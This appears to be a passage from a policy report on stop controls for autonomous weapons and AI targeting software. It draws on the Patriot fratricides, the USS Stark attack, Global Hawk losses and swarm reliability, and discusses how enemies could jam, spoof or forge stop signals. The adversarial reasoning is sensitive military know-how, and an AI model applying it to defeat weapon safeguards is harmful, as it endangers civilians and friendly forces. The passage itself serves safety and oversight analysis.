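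Many existing munitions might pass at least part of this test. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 models and found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as requiring an operator to authorise each strike and allowing that operator to call it off. The older Harpy, which hunts air-defence radars, is a well-known exception. IAI offers the Harpy's smaller successor, the Mini Harpy, with either a person in the loop or fully autonomous operation. Bode and Watts warn that human control over particular strikes may be more nominal than meaningful, and that public information is too limited to settle the question.

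### Jammed and forged stop signals

If an enemy jams the link, the munition follows the default its designers or commander chose, which is either to abort or to continue the attack. Army Technology reports that SkyStriker can hit targets without communications while "ensuring human oversight", but an operator can't cancel the dive if the signal can't get through.

Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, the enemy jams 40 of them in the dive, and 2 percent of all dives need stopping. If every jammed munition aborts, the army gives up about 39 good strikes to prevent roughly one bad one. In a crowded city, where perhaps one dive in five would need stopping, the same default would prevent eight bad strikes and 32 good ones. A commander could reasonably choose to let jammed munitions continue over an empty desert but have them abort over a town. The aborted strikes aren't necessarily lost, because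 a munition with enough power left can circle and try again when the link returns.

An aircraft that isn't attacking anything can also crash if it carries on flying without contact. In August 2011, the controller of an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed aircraft, lost every link to it over Afghanistan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*, it kept flying until ordinary turbulence threw it out of control, and it fell from 51,000 feet into an uninhabited area.

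A false stop signal destroyed another Global Hawk, worth $45 million, on 29 March 1999. According to Flight International, the aircraft was flying from Edwards Air Force Base in California when it picked up a flight-termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where staff were testing a transmitter for later flights. The two bases did not coordinate their frequencies day to day. The transmitter was more than 250 km away, but the programme manager said the aircraft was high enough to receive its signal.

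A deliberate signal could certainly do what this accidental one did. The standard termination system of the time used three tones in a simple sequence, which NASA describes as "secure but not encrypted". According to NASA's *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, the Global Hawk crash helped prompt a programme to develop encrypted commands. Some munitions already have encrypted links, including the one described in AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition*.

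Encryption hides a command's contents, but the munition must also verify who sent it. The operator's controller can attach a short code computed from the command and a secret key, and the munition ignores any command whose code is wrong. If the code is 32 bits long, an enemy who sends ten guesses a second for an hour has about one chance in 120,000 of finding a valid one. Each command also needs a number that the munition accepts only once, so that an enemy cannot record a genuine stop command and replay it.

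None of this helps against jamming. If the munition aborts whenever it loses contact, the enemy can trigger an abort by jamming the signal, without forging a stop command.

### A ship's point defence

A ship's point defence is its last protection against incoming missiles. Phalanx, the US Navy's best-known version, is a radar-guided Gatling gun that can find, track and shoot at a target by itself. Kunstmann (2025), writing for the Navy in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, says such weapons exist to respond automatically, faster than any person could.

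Suppose a ship detects a missile 15 km away, flying towards it at 300 m/s. The crew have 50 seconds before it hits. That is about the speed of an Exocet, a French anti-ship missile that skims the sea at just below the speed of sound, according to *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy*. The ship's Phalanx gun has a range of only a couple of miles, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*, so it could fire at the missile only in about the last 11 seconds. The same source gives speeds of half a mile to a mile per second for attacking missiles. At those speeds, the crew would have between 9 and 19 seconds from detection to impact, and the gun would have between two and four seconds to fire.

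A stop button is useful here if the gun is about to shoot at a friendly helicopter, but stopping the gun from shooting at a missile leaves the crew exposed. Suppose an operator mistakes a missile for a helicopter and stops the gun just as the missile comes into range. If the operator needs five seconds to realise the mistake and one more to release the gun, the gun has lost six of its 11 seconds.

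Cutting the power would therefore be about the worst way to stop this system. The safe state is to hold fire while the radar keeps tracking and the gun stays ready to resume. This resembles a category 2 stop, which isn't acceptable as a response to danger in a factory, where the machine is usually the danger, but on a ship the greater danger may be the missile. An even better control would let the operator block fire at one target while the gun continues to defend the ship against others.

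The attack on the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987 shows how much can depend on a weapon being ready. An Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. An account published by the U.S. Naval Institute puts the first launch at 21:07, from 22.5 nautical miles away, and the first hit at 21:09. The crew put the Phalanx on standby at about 21:08 but never got it into automatic mode. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that there were "only a few seconds" for defensive measures after a lookout saw a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

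The Naval Institute's account suggests that the gun might have countered both missiles if it had been on automatic and the ship had turned. This is far from certain, because the missiles approached near the edge of the gun's blind zone, and there is no sign that the gun detected them, although it was searching while on standby. The crew also failed to recognise the attack for several minutes, so no stop button caused the disaster. But a weapon that starts out stopped or is slow to resume would put other crews in a similar position.

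The button should be at the weapons console in the ship's combat information centre, with a second one for the officer in charge of the weapons. On a crewed ship, a cable can carry the command, so a jammer can't block it. If battle damage cuts the cable, sailors can go to a control panel nearer the gun. An uncrewed vessel needs a radio link. If it loses the link, it could default to holding fire more easily than a crewed ship could, because nobody aboard would die. The Navy might not accept that default for a vessel whose job is to protect a crewed ship nearby.

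Testers could evaluate the control by presenting a crew with a mix of target drones and simulated friendly aircraft. They would measure the time from the stop command to the last shot, and from the release command until the gun is ready again. They should also count needless stops as failures, since a crew could otherwise earn a perfect score by never letting the gun fire. The Navy could build on the simulation tool it already uses to plan and evaluate live-fire tests of these guns.

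### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Its operators had ways to stop it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the Army, describes these controls and why they failed.

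The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading for the Patriot battery. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also blamed missile-recognition criteria that were far too broad, a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, and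 the battery's poor communications. Some of the battery's radio equipment was still on its way from the United States. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules.

After this, commanders added a crude stop because they wanted a second look before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

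The second shoot-down happened under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. There was no ballistic missile, so the Patriot missile's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 in the area, and the missile killed the pilot.

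An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because he doubts that the crew ever knew they were shooting at an aircraft. If he is right, the abort control couldn't have helped, because the crew had no reason to use it. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, also declined to blame the operators, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

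The standby arrangement also had a basic design fault, because lifting the stop fired the weapon. EU machinery law forbids a similar fault in factory machines, which must not restart when someone releases the emergency stop. If the Patriot had returned to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher became ready, the officer's order would have readied the launcher without firing it, as the officer intended.

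Patriot's error rate was tiny per flight but alarming per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war, so two mistaken shots come to about one for every 20,000 flights. But there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, so two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles this heavily, even a very accurate system will produce a worrying share of false targets.

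The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the system engaged all nine missiles and none did damage. The board still recommended more operator oversight and control, because largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

More control would not have been enough without better training. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that earlier tests had revealed the classification errors, but nobody had told crews about them in training. An Army inquiry concluded that the system was too deadly to give to crews with so little training. Hawley had warned of this kind of failure in a 1992 paper. He doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated weapon at all, because they must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens.

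### Software that proposes targets

Shutting down a targeting decision-support system stops new proposals immediately but doesn't withdraw those it has already made. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* divides an AI-assisted attack into six stages: collecting data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. The software is used mostly before the strike, so by the time someone finds a fault, its proposals may already have become orders.

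Suppose a targeting cell discovers at 11:00 that its software has been misreading map coordinates. Officers have already approved 12 strikes based on the software's proposals, with one due each minute from 11:01 to 11:12. The cell closes the program at once. If one officer phones the units and needs two minutes to reach each one, that officer can call off six strikes at most. Two officers could call off 11, all but the first. A faster way to switch off the software, such as OpenAI's 35-second halt, would not stop any more of the strikes.

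The safe state is therefore a condition of the whole operation, in which no strike that relied on the faulty output goes ahead until a person has checked it against other information. The staff should suspend these orders instead of cancelling them, because some may be sound and soldiers under fire may be waiting for one of the strikes. The staff should check those urgent strikes first. They must also know which orders came from the software, so each proposal it makes needs a label that stays with it when somebody copies it into an order or another database.

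Anyone in the targeting cell should be able to stop the software, but normally only a commander with authority over the strikes can recall them. If that commander is asleep or in a meeting, a deputy needs the same authority. Article 14 would cover the person stopping the software more clearly than the commander recalling the strikes, because it concerns the AI system and not the orders people issue based on its recommendations.

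Some units will be out of contact, such as an aircraft keeping radio silence. Their attack orders could carry an expiry time, after which the crew may not attack without fresh confirmation. If the aircraft's order expired at 11:05 and its strike was due at 11:10, the crew would have to wait until somebody confirmed the order. This shares the weakness of abort by default for a munition, which is that an enemy who jams the confirmation can prevent a strike that should go ahead.

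The most useful test would be an exercise in which testers put a false target into the data, let it pass through approval, and then announce the fault. They would judge the stop by how many simulated strikes still went ahead and how long every unit took to acknowledge the recall, rather than by whether the program closed on a laptop.

The harder problem is noticing the fault in time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If officers approve one target a minute, a fault that takes an hour to find could affect 60 orders. Slowing the approvals would limit the damage even if nobody used the stop button.

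### Swarms without a central controller

A swarm makes it unclear what the operator is supposed to stop. Suppose 100 armed drones coordinate by exchanging messages with their neighbours, with no lead drone and no central computer. The operator sends a stop command, and the drones pass it on. If each drone independently has a 95 percent chance of receiving it, about five will keep operating on average, and the chance that all 100 stop is 0.6 percent. Even if each drone has a 99.9 percent chance, at least one will miss the command in roughly one attempt out of ten.

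These figures assume that each drone's reception is independent of the others', which is probably too optimistic. A jammer could cut off a group of neighbouring drones together, and they would keep coordinating with each other without detecting that the rest had stopped.

Relaying commands between drones also helps a forger, because one false stop could spread to the entire swarm. Each drone should therefore check that the command came from the operator instead of trusting the neighbour that relayed it. The drones also need separate places to land, or they could collide after a successful stop. Since no operator can count on reaching every drone, each one needs its own limit that works without a command.

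### Designs that could meet the requirement

| Design | Does it work without a link? | How an enemy could exploit it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and area limits | Yes | Falsify satellite positions to shift the area | Munitions and swarms |
| Abort by default | Yes | Jam the link to prevent attacks | Attacks near civilians |
| Authenticated commands | No | Jam the link or steal the key | Weapons controlled by radio |
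| Holding fire on one target | Yes, if the control is wired | Imitate a friendly aircraft | Air and missile defence |
| Expiring strike orders | Yes | Delay the confirmation | Targeting software |

Time and area limits are the best starting point for anything that flies out of its operator's reach. Directive 3000.09 already requires them for American weapons, and Bode and Watts want every country to set them. Rockets are a precedent for building such limits into the machine. A person used to watch each rocket and destroy it if it left its path and endangered the public. SpaceX first flew a rocket with a fully automatic system that does this job, a Falcon 9, in February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The system needs no stop signal from the ground, so an enemy has no such signal to jam or forge.

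A time limit also restricts the area a munition can reach, even if the enemy falsifies the satellite signals it navigates by. A Switchblade 600 loiters at 113 km/h. If it must come down within ten minutes of losing contact, it can travel no more than about 19 km at that speed. A circle with that radius is a large area near a city, but much smaller than the area the munition could cover in nearly an hour of flight.

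These designs work better together. A munition might accept only authenticated commands, abort if it loses contact over a town, and disarm itself after ten minutes whatever happens. The limits would handle failures that the button can't, and the operator could still respond to something unplanned, such as the bus.

### Whether a stop duty handicaps the side that accepts it

The military objection is that a country that accepts a duty to build stop buttons into its weapons will lose to one that doesn't, because its weapons will act more slowly, its enemies will learn to trigger the stops, and its operators will stop weapons they should have let fire.

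The experience with Patriot gives this objection some support. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. Hawley also accepts that a system needs a high level of automation against a large salvo, because operators approving each shot could be overwhelmed.

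But commanders imposed that restriction because the earlier controls had failed. A better stop button and better-trained operators might have saved two aircraft and kept Patriot in use. An army that can't reliably stop its weapons may be afraid to switch them on, which would handicap it more than having a stop button.

Arms makers' advertising is also evidence against the objection, at least for loitering munitions. Elbit, IAI and AeroVironment all advertise the ability to call off an attack and try again, which they would be unlikely to do if their customers thought it made the weapon worse. An operator who can abort can avoid hitting a bus and can also save an expensive munition for a better target. Advertising doesn't prove that armies use the feature, though, and some customers evidently want the autonomous option too.

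The objection is right about defaults. Requiring every munition to abort when it lost contact would give an advantage to an enemy whose munitions kept going. Requiring a ship's gun to hold fire whenever its operator failed to respond could be even worse, since the whole crew might die because one sailor was injured. Article 14 doesn't require either default, because it doesn't specify what a system should do when nobody can reach it.

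A sensible military version would make the stop button compulsory and let commanders choose, within limits, what a munition does by default when it loses its link. Before launch, a commander would record whether it should abort or continue, for how long, and over what area. Near civilians the rule should be to abort, even though this will sometimes let a legitimate target escape. The enemy shouldn't know which default a particular munition has, so that it can't rely on jamming to stop an attack.
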